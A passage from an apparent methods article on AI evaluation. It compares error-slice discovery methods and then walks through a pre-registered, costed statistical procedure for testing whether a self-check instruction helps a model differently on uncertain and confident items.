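|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 83% / 76% | 84% / 66% | 91% / 86% |
| Domino | 62% / 24% | 64% / 53% | 86% / 40% |
| GEORGE | 18% / 8% | 41% / 15% | 84% / 72% |
| HiBug2 | 25% / 25% | 40% / 39% | 50% / 44% |
| Spotlight | 0% / 4% | 10% / 9% | 13% / 11% |

CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it groups only the images that the classifier got wrong. Known problem groups are overrepresented among errors, so even a random sample of errors would contain more images from those groups than a random sample of all images. The method also requires a classifier that first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "blonde hair", which ordinary language models don't do.

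The scores also overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because the researchers matched each known group to the best of the discovered ones. Someone searching for unknown problems can't tell which discovered group is the good match. Neither measure accounts for how much of the problem group a method missed. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), researchers usually avoid measuring this because discovered and known groups often split or merge, so the result depends heavily on how they are matched.

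In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an algorithm chooses a small number of examples for people to label as belonging to a problem group or not. The paper tests this method on the classification of toxic comments. Repantis and colleagues ran an automatic search, SliceLine, on LongBench v2 and found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, against 51% overall. In a separate analysis of named properties on the same benchmark, the most promising property showed a difference of 36 points in the first half of the data but only 5 points in the second. Search results are therefore candidates to test on new trials. A search for errors also has to be adapted to find conditional effects, for example by looking for groups in which results differ unusually widely between two prompts.

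### A worked procedure

Suppose an evaluator suspects that the instruction "Check your answer before you submit it" helps a model when it is unsure but makes it abandon correct answers when it is confident. The evaluation has 1,000 items. Before collecting any data, the evaluator registers a plan on a public site such as the Open Science Framework. The plan states how the items will be split, the expected direction of the effect, the number of trials and the statistical test.

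The next step is to measure the model's uncertainty on separate trials. The model attempts every item ten times without the instruction, and an item counts as unsure if the most common answer appears seven times or fewer. Suppose this gives 200 unsure items and 800 confident ones. The evaluator uses these 10,000 trials only to sort the items.

For planning, the evaluator assumes that a single trial has an average variance of 0.20 on unsure items and 0.05 on confident ones. The evaluator also assumes that the instruction's true effect varies across items, with a standard deviation of 15 points among unsure items and 5 points among confident ones. Five trials per item under each prompt would take 10,000 trials and give the interaction a standard error of 2.3 points. Nearly all of this error comes from the unsure items. Running ten trials per prompt on each unsure item and two on each confident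 item would take 7,200 trials and lower the standard error to 1.9 points, enough to detect an interaction of about 5.4 points with 80% power.

Suppose accuracy then rises by 9 points on the unsure items and falls by 2 on the confident ones. With every item weighted equally, the overall effect is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 2 = +0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to 1.7. The interaction is 11 points, with an interval from about 7 to 15. To calibrate the test, the evaluator shuffles the "unsure" and "confident" labels across items several thousand times and checks how often the standardised interaction is at least as large as it was with the original labels.

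Another 7,200 trials on the same items would help rule out luck in the first set of trials, but a claim about other questions requires new items, which also need sorting. The evaluator then reports both conditional effects, the interaction, and the overall effect, along with every other split examined, including those that showed nothing. If there were twelve other splits, the evaluator applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all twelve and labels any findings as exploratory.

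The whole procedure takes 24,400 trials. Reporting only the average, with one trial per item under each prompt, would take 2,000 trials and give a standard error of about 1.3 points. At one cent per trial, the whole procedure costs $244 and the average alone costs $20, and the larger sum is easy to justify. But Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task on some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $100 per trial, the procedure would cost $2.4 million, compared with $200,000 for the average alone.

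The sorting trials are the easiest to cut, because records of the same model's earlier attempts can replace them, which reduces the total to 14,400 trials. The replication is less urgent for a single registered test whose result is more than five standard errors from zero than for a split found by searching.

The instruction appears to make no difference on average, but giving it only on questions where the model is unsure would raise the overall score by 1.8 points. A product can't attempt every user's question ten times to find out whether the model is unsure, so to get this gain the developer would need a measure of uncertainty that takes less compute and sorts questions nearly as well.
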